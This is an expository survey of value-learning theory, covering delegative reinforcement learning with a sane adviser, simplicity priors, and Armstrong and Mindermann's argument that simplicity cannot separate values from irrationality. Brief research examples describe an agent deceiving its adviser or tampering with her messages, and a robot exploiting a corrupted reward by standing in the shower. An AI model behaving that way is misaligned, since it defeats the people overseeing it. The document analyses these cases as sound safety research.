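In Kosoy's setting, the agent can choose the next action itself or delegate it to an adviser. The adviser's action affects the environment just as the agent's own would, and the agent sees both what she did and what happened. In the 2019 paper, the agent knows the reward function but not the dynamics.

The adviser doesn't have to be very good. Kosoy calls her ε-sane if she meets two conditions in every state:

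1. She never takes an action that reduces the value achievable in the long run.
2. She takes a long-run optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

A person who avoids disasters but otherwise chooses at random can qualify. Delegating every choice to her would therefore be safe but not very productive.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which specifies both the dynamics and how the adviser behaves. It then proceeds as follows:

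1. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and plans the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses that it hasn't discarded. If the adviser would never take that action under one of them, the agent delegates instead.
3. It updates its probabilities after each step and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

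If the agent discards its current hypothesis, it spends the rest of the interval taking any action that passes the check, and delegates when no action passes.

With the two buttons, suppose the agent draws the hypothesis that the left one is good. Under the other hypothesis, a sane adviser would never press the left button, so the agent delegates to the adviser. If she presses the left button, the agent knows that it is safe and needs no more help. Now suppose she can also wait, and presses the good button only 1% of the time. The agent learns nothing while she waits, so it needs an average of 100 delegations to find out which button is good.

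This example also shows why the agent can eventually stop delegating. It delegates only when its hypotheses differ on what the adviser might do, so seeing what she does gives it information on average. The agent lacked only a limited amount of information to begin with, which limits the expected number of delegations.

### What the regret bound requires

Let t be the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Kosoy proves that, for a long enough horizon, total regret grows at most in proportion to t^(3/4) and the number of delegations grows roughly as t^(1/4). Making the horizon 16 times as long therefore multiplies the bound on total regret by 8, halves the bound on regret per step, and roughly doubles the total number of delegations.

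The guarantee assumes that one of the hypotheses is true and that the adviser is sane in the environment that hypothesis describes. The designer must also know the horizon in advance, because the length of the intervals and the threshold for discarding hypotheses depend on it. The numbers of states, actions and hypotheses must be finite.

The bound on regret per step grows quickly with the number of hypotheses, N. It is proportional to at least N^1.5 / t^(1/4), where t is the horizon. Regret per step can't exceed 1, so with a thousand hypotheses and every other factor in the bound equal to 1, the bound gives no information until the horizon exceeds 10¹⁸ steps. Actual performance could be far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that the method would be practical with a prior over many hypotheses.

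Finite MDPs also exclude a kind of mistake that a sane adviser might make. Suppose an agent fills a warehouse with red and blue parts for as long as it likes, then opens for business and discovers that customers want only one colour. Each wrong part does little harm, so a sane adviser may choose colours at random. The agent can't learn the right colour from her choices or the environment until it opens, when half the stock is wrong. A finite MDP can't represent this problem, because its state would have to count an unlimited number of parts.

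### When only the adviser knows the goal

In Kosoy's first version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent also has to learn the reward function. The adviser knows both the environment and the reward, while the agent knows neither, so the adviser's actions show the agent what is valuable as well as what is safe. The environment doesn't have to be an MDP, and the set of hypotheses can be countably infinite.

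In exchange, the adviser must be more rational. A follow-up essay, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, gives the condition as a form of softmax choice:

P(action) = P(her most likely action) × exp(−β × loss)

The loss is the share of long-run value that the action gives up, and β must grow faster than t^(2/3) as the horizon t gets longer. For a horizon of a million steps, t^(2/3) is 10,000. With β at that level, an action that wastes one step's reward is 99% as likely as the best action. But an action that gives up 1% of all future value is only e⁻¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the best action, so the adviser must almost never make large mistakes, though she can often make small ones.

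Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, compares the two versions:

| | Agent must learn the reward | Agent sees the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | General | Finite MDP |
| Adviser | Favours the best action at every step | Avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally |
| Total regret over n steps | Up to about n^(2/3) | Up to about n^(3/4) |

The version that learns values relies on much stronger assumptions about the human, including that people make large mistakes only with vanishing probability. This is a serious limitation, because a smoker who wants to quit but keeps smoking, for example, gives up a lot of long-run value every day.

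People also don't know the true environment, so Kosoy considers an adviser who acts on her beliefs about it. If the agent's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated, the agent does about as well as the best policy according to her beliefs, so she would see running it as close to her best option. But if she is wrong about whether an action is a trap, the agent can make the same mistake.

The same approach offers some protection against manipulation. Kosoy uses the term "corrupt" for states in which the adviser is no longer reliable, for example because the agent has deceived her or tampered with her messages, and treats them much like traps. If the adviser would never take the actions that lead to a corrupt state, the agent learns to avoid those actions too. According to *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, this also protects the agent from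 harmful changes to itself.

Kosoy acknowledges that the requirement on the adviser is still unrealistic. It also rules out an important use of AI, since an adviser who can already avoid every catastrophe doesn't need an agent to prevent one. MIRI's announcement mentions a later variant in which the agent can handle catastrophes that the adviser couldn't handle alone.

### Safe eventually or safe throughout

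In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a 2019 blog post, Michael Cohen argues that no value learner is guaranteed to stay safe for its whole lifetime. Suppose an agent correctly recognises evidence about what people want. Since it can learn almost any utility function, some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, and they have a tiny but positive probability of flipping exactly the bits needed to make the agent remember that sequence.

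Over a long enough time, the proportion of flipped bits settles at a very low level, which a competent learner should be able to handle. Cohen therefore expects the agent to be asymptotically safe, or safe in the long run. He isn't worried about cosmic rays themselves and considers the risk worth taking, but he asks whether designers can aim to prove anything stronger than asymptotic safety.

Kosoy replied that delegative reinforcement learning is "safe not just asymptotically", because its regret bound applies at a finite horizon. Another commenter suggested a similar guarantee, that the agent is probably close to optimal after a given time, with explicit numbers for "probably" and "close". The commenter thought such results were likely for MDPs but not for general environments.

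The two positions are compatible. Cohen's argument rules out only safety with probability 1, which Kosoy's theorem doesn't guarantee. The theorem bounds expected regret, but the agent still has a small chance of discarding the true hypothesis and then entering a trap. The proof also assumes that the algorithm runs as written, so it doesn't cover flipped bits.

A finite bound seems a better target than an asymptotic guarantee. An agent could make terrible decisions for a million years and still be asymptotically safe, whereas a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster would be acceptable for most purposes. Finding an adviser who meets the conditions is harder. Cohen asked whether the agent only takes actions it has already seen a person take, and Kosoy answered that it generalises to actions the adviser could take. Its safety therefore depends on how well its hypotheses describe the adviser.

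Kosoy also proposed extending the guarantee beyond finite MDPs by assuming that the adviser never strays so far from the best course that returning to it would take too long. One reply was that this is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy disagreed, arguing that most superficially reasonable actions have no very important irreversible consequences. That is probably true of a robot tidying an attic, provided it asks before throwing out letters.

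## Simplicity priors and what they do well

A common way to spread a prior over an infinite list of hypotheses is to give shorter descriptions more probability. A theorem guarantees that this works well for predicting observations. The guarantee does not extend to inferring values, because one step fails, although short reward functions still have some advantages.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

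The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) compares one thousand 9s in a row with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but a program for the random number has to contain its digits, which takes about 3,300 bits. K depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of universal Turing machine, which is a machine that can run the programs of any other. No algorithm can compute K for every object, so practical methods have to approximate it.

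A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest program, so each extra bit halves the probability. At the fork in the path, suppose the shortest program for the reward function of a woman who likes the view is 20 bits long. The shortest program for one who likes the garden is 23 bits long, since it has to specify two numbers (−4 for the muddy path and 5 for the garden). The prior odds are 2³, or 8 to 1, in favour of the view. If these are the only candidates, the garden gets a probability of 1/9, about 11%.

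### Why the language hardly matters for prediction

Ray Solomonoff's method, first published in 1964, predicts the next observation by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every computable source. Each source starts with a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that source, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as observations arrive. An essentially equivalent version feeds random bits to a universal machine and uses the probability that the output begins with a given string. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) describes the likely strings as those with many short explanations.

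Suppose the true source produces one fixed sequence and has complexity K. It gives that sequence a probability of 1 and has a weight of 2^(−K) in the average, so the average gives every beginning of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K). This probability is also the product of p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, where pₜ is the probability that the method gave to the correct symbol at step t. Taking logarithms gives

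−ln p₁ − ln p₂ − ln p₃ − … ≤ K × ln 2

The probability left for wrong symbols at each step, 1 − pₜ, is never larger than −ln pₜ, so its total over all steps is also at most K × ln 2. For a 100-bit source, that is about 69, even if the sequence never ends. For sources that involve chance, nearly the same limit applies to the squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all steps and averaged over what the source might produce. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result justifying the method for long sequences of low complexity.

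Changing the language changes K by a limited amount, because a program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, the 100-bit source has a complexity of at most 1,100 bits in the new language, and the limit on total error rises from 69 to 762. Over a million predictions, the new limit still averages less than 0.001 per prediction.

Real predictors only approximate this ideal. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a predictor whose expected total log loss is at most η bits above the ideal predictor's. Its extra error is at most of order η when averaged over sources according to the prior, but for a single source it can grow in proportion to η × 2^K. With η = 0.001 and K = 20, that is about 1,000, ignoring constant factors, while the ideal predictor's error is at most about 14. A trained model can therefore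 do very well on average and badly on a rare, complicated source.

### The step that fails for values

The bound covers predicted observations. A Solomonoff predictor that observes the woman on the old paths will learn that she goes left 73% of the time, which is enough to predict her choices there. Both reward functions imply this 73%, so the predictor makes the same forecast whether the odds between them are 8 to 1 or 1 to 8.

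A robot that has to choose for her after the rerouting needs those odds, which stay at 8 to 1 against the garden. The robot should take her right if the garden's probability is above 10%, and these odds make it about 11%, so the robot takes her right. In a language that needs one more bit to describe the garden reward function, the probability falls to 1/17, about 6%, and the robot takes her left. A language with a short built-in command for gardens might reverse the odds. One bit hardly affects a predictor's total error, but it changes the robot's choice here, however long the robot has watched her.

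If she walks the rerouted paths herself, the predictor will correct its forecast, and the bound on total error covers those walks too. But the robot has to act before she walks them, and some choices may never come up unless a robot creates them.

One way to defend a simplicity prior is to require a "natural" language, without odd built-in commands. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine, but notes that nobody has agreed on one. A rough standard is probably good enough for prediction, but even two languages that everyone considers natural could easily differ by the bit that determines which values an agent infers.

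### An agent that keeps a bad prior

A universal prior can also mislead an agent about its environment if the agent never tries the actions that would reveal the error. AIXI plans with a simplicity prior over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a designer can choose the universal machine so that AIXI follows almost any policy the designer wants.

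Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy gets every third bit right. Leike and Hutter add a hypothesis under which the environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. They give this hypothesis a weight of 0.5 and leave the ordinary mixture of environments with, say, 0.05. While the agent follows the policy, both predict the same observations, so the added hypothesis keeps its 91% share of the total weight. Deviating then has an expected reward of at most 0.09 per step, while following the policy earns about 0.33. AIXI therefore gets a third of the bits right indefinitely, fewer than it would by guessing at random.

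A threat to future rewards doesn't affect an agent that cares only about its next guess. For AIXI in general, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that there can be no counterpart to the theorem that limits how much the language affects prediction. Requiring short interpreters doesn't obviously help either. With the weights above, the bad machine needs at most four extra bits to run the good machine's programs. The length of the interpreter that the good machine needs to run the bad machine's programs depends partly on the complexity of the policy that the threat enforces, so a very simple policy, such as doing nothing, adds little length.

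There are exceptions. In an MDP where the agent can always return to any state, its behaviour eventually approaches the best possible as it looks further and further ahead. In other environments, extra exploration can show the agent that a threat is empty, but Leike and Hutter warn that the known method requires the agent to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

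### Where a universal agent's utilities come from

The original AIXI receives a reward with each observation, so its simplicity prior also covers reward functions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that this prior makes simpler reward functions exponentially more likely. This is less of a problem than at the fork, because AIXI sees the rewards for the actions it takes and can correct its guesses about those rewards.

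*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a generalization of AIXI in which the agent has a utility u(h) for each history h. Setting u to the latest reward recovers AIXI. In Wyeth and Hutter's version, the simplicity penalty applies only to environments. The designers supply the utility function, so the agent has a prior over what will happen but doesn't infer what to value.

Even with a given utility function, the designers must decide how to interpret hypotheses that stop making predictions partway through. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the predictions each time. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the end of the predictions means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers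 action 1. If it means only that the hypothesis makes no further predictions, a pessimistic agent can assume the worst rewards that are possible afterwards. These are 1 per step, so always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3, and the agent prefers action 2. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the end of a hypothesis's predictions tends to coincide with death.

An agent that learns values, like Dewey's, would replace the fixed utility function u with a distribution over utility functions. Weighting each function by 2^(−K) is possible, but it brings back the problem at the fork.

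### When short reward functions help

A simplicity prior is much more useful when the candidates predict different behaviour and the learner has a roughly correct human model. Suppose a woman chooses between two meals on each of 20 menus and takes the one without meat 18 times. A short reward function, "no meat", takes 12 bits to write down. A longer one that scores every meal separately takes 40 bits but fits all 20 choices. If the learner assumes that she picks the meal she values more 90% of the time, the two exceptions count against the short function by 6.3 bits, far less than its 28-bit advantage in length. The learner then favours "no meat" by more than 3 million to 1. The short function also applies to meals she has never seen, for which the long one has no scores.

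The data can still outweigh this preference. If she goes through the same menus repeatedly and makes the same two exceptions, the long function becomes more probable than the short one in the fifth round. The result also depends on how the learner models her, since a learner that assumed she never makes mistakes would reject "no meat" after the first exception. If the learner also has to infer how she makes mistakes, it must use simplicity to choose between whole pairs of planner and reward function, which is harder.

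*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) infers reward functions as Python programs. A language model writes candidate programs based on expert and random behaviour. The system scores each candidate by how well it separates expert states from the others, and the language model then revises the better ones using their code and the states they got wrong. The system can also train an agent on the best program and use the agent's behaviour to find further faults.

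The main comparison is with GAIL, a method that trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's. The table lists success rates on some tasks from BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions.

| Task | Agent trained on the true reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
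| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Swap two balls between rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multi-task setting | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

(Both GRACE and GAIL had the stated number of demonstrations for each task.)

GRACE did at least as well as GAIL on all 20 individual tasks. It narrowly won three of four tests with simulated walking robots against a version of GAIL trained on 200 demonstrations, but clearly lost on the humanoid, scoring 5,809 points to GAIL's 6,521. Sapora and colleagues also inferred rewards for three tasks in an Android clock app from 8 to 12 demonstrations each.

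GRACE's results are good evidence that programs can be an efficient way to represent rewards, but weaker evidence that simplicity itself helps. GRACE has no explicit penalty for program length, and its program for setting a timer runs to more than 200 lines. The language model already contains a lot of information about balls, doors and timers. In BabyAI, the programs also read an exact description of the grid, while GAIL's network received images. The demonstrations came from a program that solves the tasks optimally, so they contained no human mistakes.

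Some of the failures came from overly simple reward functions. In the task with two doors, GRACE often produced a program that ignored the order in which the agent should open them. In the task with two balls, its program sometimes rewarded the agent for picking them up and dropping them anywhere. Sapora and colleagues say that a relevant example of failure easily fixes such errors, but this requires someone to know which example to supply.

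### Are human values simple?

AI safety researchers have often treated human values as too complicated or inconsistent to write down. Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, argues that they are inconsistent and changing, and so can never be programmed into a machine. The essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that inconsistency may be a hopeful sign. It argues that evolution had to shape motivation through a few channels so that small genetic changes could adjust behaviour. Passing many concerns through so few channels loses information, which makes people inconsistent but might leave a learner with only a few numbers to estimate.

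The essay supports this with Abbeel and Ng's formula for the number of demonstrations needed to match an expert. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives more than 20 billion for values with 1,000 features and about 120 million for values with ten. The essay concludes that learning complex values would be hopeless. But the formula only gives a sufficient number, and far fewer demonstrations might be enough. The essay's proposed test is more promising. If values have about ten dimensions, a model's ability to predict people's comparisons should improve quickly at first and level off after roughly 150 comparisons.

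One commenter cited language models as further evidence that values are simple. Training a model to write bad code can make it behave badly in many other ways, and often one or a few directions in the model's internal activity control this. Another commenter replied that a model probably also has only a few directions for "elephant", yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. The direction works only because the rest of the model already contains the concept. The first commenter accepted much of this, but argued that a decent approximation of goodness must fit into about 8 gigabytes, since models of that size have one. But 8 gigabytes is 64 billion bits, so this hardly shows that values are simple.

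Another objection is that a simple reward system in the brain can produce complicated values, because what people learn to care about also depends on their experience.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* also defines conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs something given other information as input. A learner that already understands quiet, sunshine and money may need very few bits to encode "She wants a quiet, sunny and cheap holiday", while one that doesn't may need a great many. Human values could therefore be complex in themselves and still fairly simple given the concepts a language model has learned from human writing. This seems the most plausible version of the bottleneck argument.

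A simplicity prior would reduce the number of observations a learner needs, but it wouldn't separate reward functions that predict the same behaviour. The fork has only two unknowns, but watching her on the old paths doesn't determine their values.

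## Whether simplicity can separate values from irrationality

A preference for short reward functions worked well in the example with 20 menus, where the learner assumed that the woman picked the meal she valued more 90% of the time. A learner that doesn't know how people go wrong has to infer both their values and their irrationality from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity can't separate the two. They prove part of their case, but the rest is a conjecture that other researchers dispute.

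### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

In their framework, a planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and bias, so it serves as a deterministic version of the human model in Bayes' rule. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. For example, a man who eats a whole packet of biscuits every evening may value biscuits and plan well, or he may value his health but plan badly because he gives in to temptation.

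Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the dynamics and the person's entire policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. This includes what she would say if asked about her values. Watching her for longer can't help, because the learner can already predict everything she does. It only has to choose between the compatible pairs.

Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy under some planner. The one-line proof is to choose, for any policy π, the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Such results are called "no free lunch" theorems, after proofs that no search method beats the others across all possible problems. *Reward learning summary* adds that a learner also can't infer the planner without assuming something about the reward.

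Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent that presses one button until somebody flips a switch, then presses a different button from then on. The switch may have forced the agent to act against its wishes, freed it to do what it always wanted, or changed what it enjoys. All three explanations fit everything the agent does, and knowing its complete algorithm doesn't settle which is right.

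This ambiguity is greater than the one caused by reward shaping. The economists' models that Rawat and Rust review are also ambiguous, but they hold fixed the planner, the rule that turns rewards and beliefs into choices. When the learner knows the planner, the dynamics and the discount factor, a softmax chooser's policy determines the reward except for one number per state. If the learner doesn't know the planner, the policy doesn't restrict the reward at all.

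A similar result holds for people who learn from distorted memories. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that an observer who sees only actions can't distinguish a biased agent in one environment from an unbiased agent in another. Suppose a gambler remembers one loss in five as a win. On a machine that pays out half the time, she remembers winning 60% of the time. A gambler with a perfect memory would remember the same win rate on a machine that pays out 60% of the time, so the two gamblers would make the same choices.

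### Half of the worst possible regret

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already proved a limit on how well an agent can do under this kind of ignorance. If an agent knows nothing about which rewards are corrupt, then whatever policy it follows, its worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have. In their example, a house robot gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. Without knowing which rewards are corrupt, the robot can't tell that it should stay out of the shower, since the shower reward may be correct and the reward for baking cakes false.

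The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Suppose the policies available to a robot score between −10 and 10 under R, and the robot follows one that scores 6. If R is right, the robot's regret is 4. If −R is right, its policy scores −6 while the best scores 10, so its regret is 16. The two regrets always add up to 20, which is also the largest regret possible under either reward function. At least one of them must therefore be 10 or more, so no policy can have a worst-case regret below 10. A policy that scores 0 has a regret of exactly 10 in both cases.

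Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to values by replacing the unknown corruption with an unknown planner. A reviewer of their paper saw little new in that step and wanted more emphasis on their results about simplicity. That seems fair, because the bound concerns the worst case, and a learner with good reason to consider −R improbable could ignore the bound. Researchers usually escape no-free-lunch theorems by giving simpler hypotheses more weight, so the important question is whether a simplicity prior gives the learner such a reason here.

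### Four explanations that cost almost nothing

Let (p, R) be the intended pair of planner and reward function, which people would endorse as a fair account of someone's values and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann construct four alternative pairs. They use a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function R_π, which gives 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other. They also define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so the negative of the greedy planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

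| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and acts as she does anyway |
| Greedy | R_π | She wants to do exactly what she does, and never fails |
| Negative of greedy | −R_π | She wants to avoid everything she does, and always fails |
| −p | −R | She wants the opposite of what people think, and plans in the opposite way |

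All four pairs are compatible with π. In the last pair, the two minus signs cancel, so −p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π. The first three are called degenerate pairs because they contain no information about her beyond her policy.

To see what these rivals cost, let K(p, R) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a pair. Take that program for any compatible pair, and add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The result is π. A few more instructions wrap π in a planner that ignores its input and attach a reward of zero. These extra instructions are the same for every person and every pair, so if they take at most c bits,

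K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

This holds for every compatible pair (p, R), including the simplest one, so the degenerate pair is within c bits of the minimum. The same reasoning applies to the other two degenerate pairs, which need a short search for the highest or lowest reward. For the negated pair, the program only reverses two signs. Reversing them again restores the original, so K(p, R) and K(−p, −R) differ by at most c.

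Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if c bits are enough for each of these constructions, and reasonable if c is small enough to satisfy our intuitions. They need a condition like this because a language could encode the intended pair as a single "0" and make every other pair extremely long. Choosing the simplest pair would then give the right answer, but only because the designer had put it there. The proof follows mostly from the definition, so the substantial claim is that c is small in ordinary programming languages. This is plausible, since finding a maximum takes a short loop and reversing a sign takes one character, but the paper gives no figure for c. A reviewer of an earlier version asked for an upper limit, because the number of pairs within c bits of the minimum can grow exponentially with c.

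### Two snacks and one bias

Suppose a woman takes either an apple or a packet of crisps from a shelf every afternoon. She takes the apple when she has time, and whichever is at the front when she is rushed. Most people would say that she prefers apples but grabs the nearest thing when she is in a hurry.

Suppose a small language has 16 symbols, so each symbol takes 4 bits. "Best" picks the option with the highest reward, and "worst" picks the one with the lowest. "Likes" gives a reward of 1 to the snack whose name follows it and 0 to the other. "Obeys" gives 1 for following the rule written after it and 0 otherwise. Her behaviour is written "if rushed front apple", meaning she takes the front item if she is rushed and the apple if she isn't. The learner considers five explanations.

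| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | Bits | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers apples | if rushed front best | likes apple | 24 | 5.2% |
| Prefers crisps | if rushed front worst | likes crisps | 24 | 5.2% |
| Wants nothing | if rushed front apple | zero | 20 | 83.9% |
| Wants to follow her rule | best | obeys if rushed front apple | 24 | 5.2% |
| Wants to break her rule | worst | minus obeys if rushed front apple | 28 | 0.3% |

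Each extra symbol divides the prior probability by 2⁴, or 16. All five explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, so watching her never changes these probabilities. The odds are 16 to 1 that she wants nothing rather than that she prefers apples. The odds between preferring apples and preferring crisps are even, because "worst" is as short as "best" and "crisps" is as short as "apple". (The reward function for liking crisps is the negated one plus 1 for both snacks, which makes no difference to any choice.)

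The outcome can be quite different for someone who makes more varied choices. Suppose another woman chooses among thousands of things, and the shortest description of her behaviour consists of a planner and a reward function, 30 symbols in all. The language also has a symbol, "run", that applies a planner to a reward function. A program in which she wants nothing now has to contain the whole intended pair plus "run" and "zero", which makes it 8 bits longer than the pair alone. The odds are therefore 256 to 1 against her wanting nothing. They are 4,096 to 1 against her wanting to follow her own rule, and 65,536 to 1 against her wanting to break it.

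Armstrong and Mindermann's inequality holds for both women with c = 16, so it can't show which of them is more like a real person. Two explanations can be of "comparable complexity" in their sense even though one is thousands of times more probable than the other.

The opposite reward is harder to rule out by simplicity. If the second woman's reward function is a list of scores with plus and minus signs, reversing all the signs and replacing "best" with "worst" does not lengthen the description. Similarly, in engineering, a program that minimises a cost is no longer than one that maximises a reward. The code does not show whether a number stands for something she seeks or something she avoids.

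### Is the intended pair more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that real people are like the first woman, so that the intended pair is well above the minimum length. If it were even 100 bits above, a simplicity prior would put odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 against it, pushing the learner away from the truth. They call the conjecture informal because they have no exact definition of a reasonable pair, and they add that anyone who had one would probably have solved the problem already.

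The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has replied to each of their three arguments for it. He proposes a rival claim, the "Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis", that the intended pair happens to be the simplest way to generate a person's behaviour. He doesn't believe this hypothesis, but he thinks their arguments fail to rule it out.

Their first argument is that human irrationality is very complicated. In one experiment they cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A reasonable planner has to specify how large this anchoring effect is, for whom, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It has to do the same for every other bias. People find it easy to judge each other's mistakes, but an ability that feels easy can still be complicated. People also recognise faces easily, and researchers took decades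 to program that.

Kokotajlo's reply, which seems correct, is that the intended pair can be extremely complex and still be the shortest pair that generates people's behaviour. A messy brain in a varied world produces complicated behaviour, so every pair compatible with it will be long. The conjecture requires the intended pair to be longer than its rivals. A list of biases doesn't show that it is, because the rivals also have to reproduce all the behaviour those biases cause.

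*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) more directly disputes that values are complex. Someone who sees Miriam getting a flu shot can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from that, that she values not having the flu. Because values support each other in this way, a learner could derive many of them from a few, which would make R shorter. But each inference assumes that Miriam chooses suitable means to her ends, which is an assumption about her planner, and the argument doesn't show that her biases are any simpler.

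### More information and more complexity

The second argument is that the intended pair contains information that behaviour lacks. For every action, it determines how far the person falls short of what would be best for her. This shortfall is trivial under the degenerate pairs, since it is always zero under two of them and the maximum at every step under the third. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* states that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full human policy.

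People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices in the Allais paradox were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A learner that knows only what someone does would need extra bits of information to choose between these judgements.

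Armstrong's later *toy model of preference bias and extra information* counts the extra bits needed to separate preferences from biases in a small case. A woman bids for milk or dark chocolate, and her bid moves €10 towards any number she has just heard. She may be biased, or she may enjoy naming a price close to that number. She may prefer milk chocolate, or she may prefer dark but be swayed by the pleasant word "sweet" on the milk chocolate. Six combinations produce the same bids, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, extra bits.

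Kokotajlo objects that one thing can contain more information than another without being more complex. Every method of producing a behaviour contains information beyond the behaviour itself, namely which method it is. If that information always required extra bits, even the shortest program for a policy would be more complex than the policy. This is impossible, because the policy's complexity is the length of that program.

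Armstrong replied with an analogy to compressed files. A file that unpacks into two unrelated pictures must be larger than one that unpacks into only the first. Likewise, the intended pair unpacks into both her behaviour and a detailed record of her biases. Kokotajlo answered that this begs the question by assuming that the record of biases is unrelated to the shortest program for her behaviour.

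A standard theorem about Kolmogorov complexity shows exactly where they disagree. For any compatible pair, up to a constant,

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*)

where π* is the shortest program for her behaviour and the last term is the number of bits needed to get from that program to the pair. For the woman with two snacks, K(π) is 16 bits, the intended pair takes 24, and the last term is therefore 8. For the woman whose behaviour is best described by a planner and a reward function, the last term is essentially zero, since the program already contains both parts.

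Kokotajlo is right that extra information need not add complexity, but Armstrong is also right that it adds none only if the shortest program for behaviour happens to separate values from irrationality where people would. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but he took the lack of any known simple way to compute biases from behaviour as evidence against it.

### Would the same reasoning defeat physics?

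That reply leads to the third argument, that people have looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour for thousands of years without success. Economists tried "revealed preference", which assumes that people choose rationally, but failing to reach a goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail. Philosophers have proposed methods such as John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgements until the two agree. Armstrong and Mindermann consider such proposals underdefined and disputed.

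Kokotajlo points out that physicists haven't finished their search either, and he extends the comparison to the whole argument. Physics explains the history of the world by applying laws to initial conditions, much as a planner is applied to a reward. This kind of explanation also has degenerate versions. The initial conditions could be an empty void, where the only law is that the actual history happens, or they could be the entire history, with laws that do nothing. Each version needs only a few more bits than the shortest true account. If these versions don't prevent us from using simplicity to find the laws of physics, he argues, their counterparts shouldn't prevent us from using it to find values.

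In the discussion, Rohin Shah accepted that the argument applies to physics to some extent. He wrote that a simplicity prior can predict both future events and human behaviour, and that the trouble starts when someone wants to use one of the two parts separately. He expects this to go better in physics, where simple laws that stay the same when the starting conditions change probably exist, but he would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that they were trying to maximise. Armstrong added that physicists with unlimited data and perfect reasoning could answer all their questions, including what would have happened in other circumstances, but that someone studying people with the same advantages would still have to decide what to call a bias.

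Another participant pointed out what may be the clearest difference from physics, where the same laws can be seen operating on many different starting points. A "law" that merely records a ball's fall from one metre is useless for predicting its fall from two. A learner sees only a single policy, the output of one planner applied to one unknown reward function, and never sees the same person's planner operate on several known ones. One possible remedy is to observe people whose goals are already known, but simplicity alone doesn't provide those observations.

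### The minus sign

Shah also roughly estimated that if N decompositions are about as complex as the correct one, the correct one has about a 1/N chance of being the simplest. Kokotajlo replied that similar complexity is very different from equal complexity. Anyone can add a pointless twist to a good theory, but a search for the shortest theory finds the version without the twist first.

Kokotajlo has the better argument here, as long as the rivals really are twisted versions of the intended pair. A thousand rivals, each 20 bits longer than the intended pair, together have about a thousandth of its weight. The reply doesn't help if the shortest program for behaviour contains no recognisable planner or reward, because the intended pair is then itself one of the longer descriptions.

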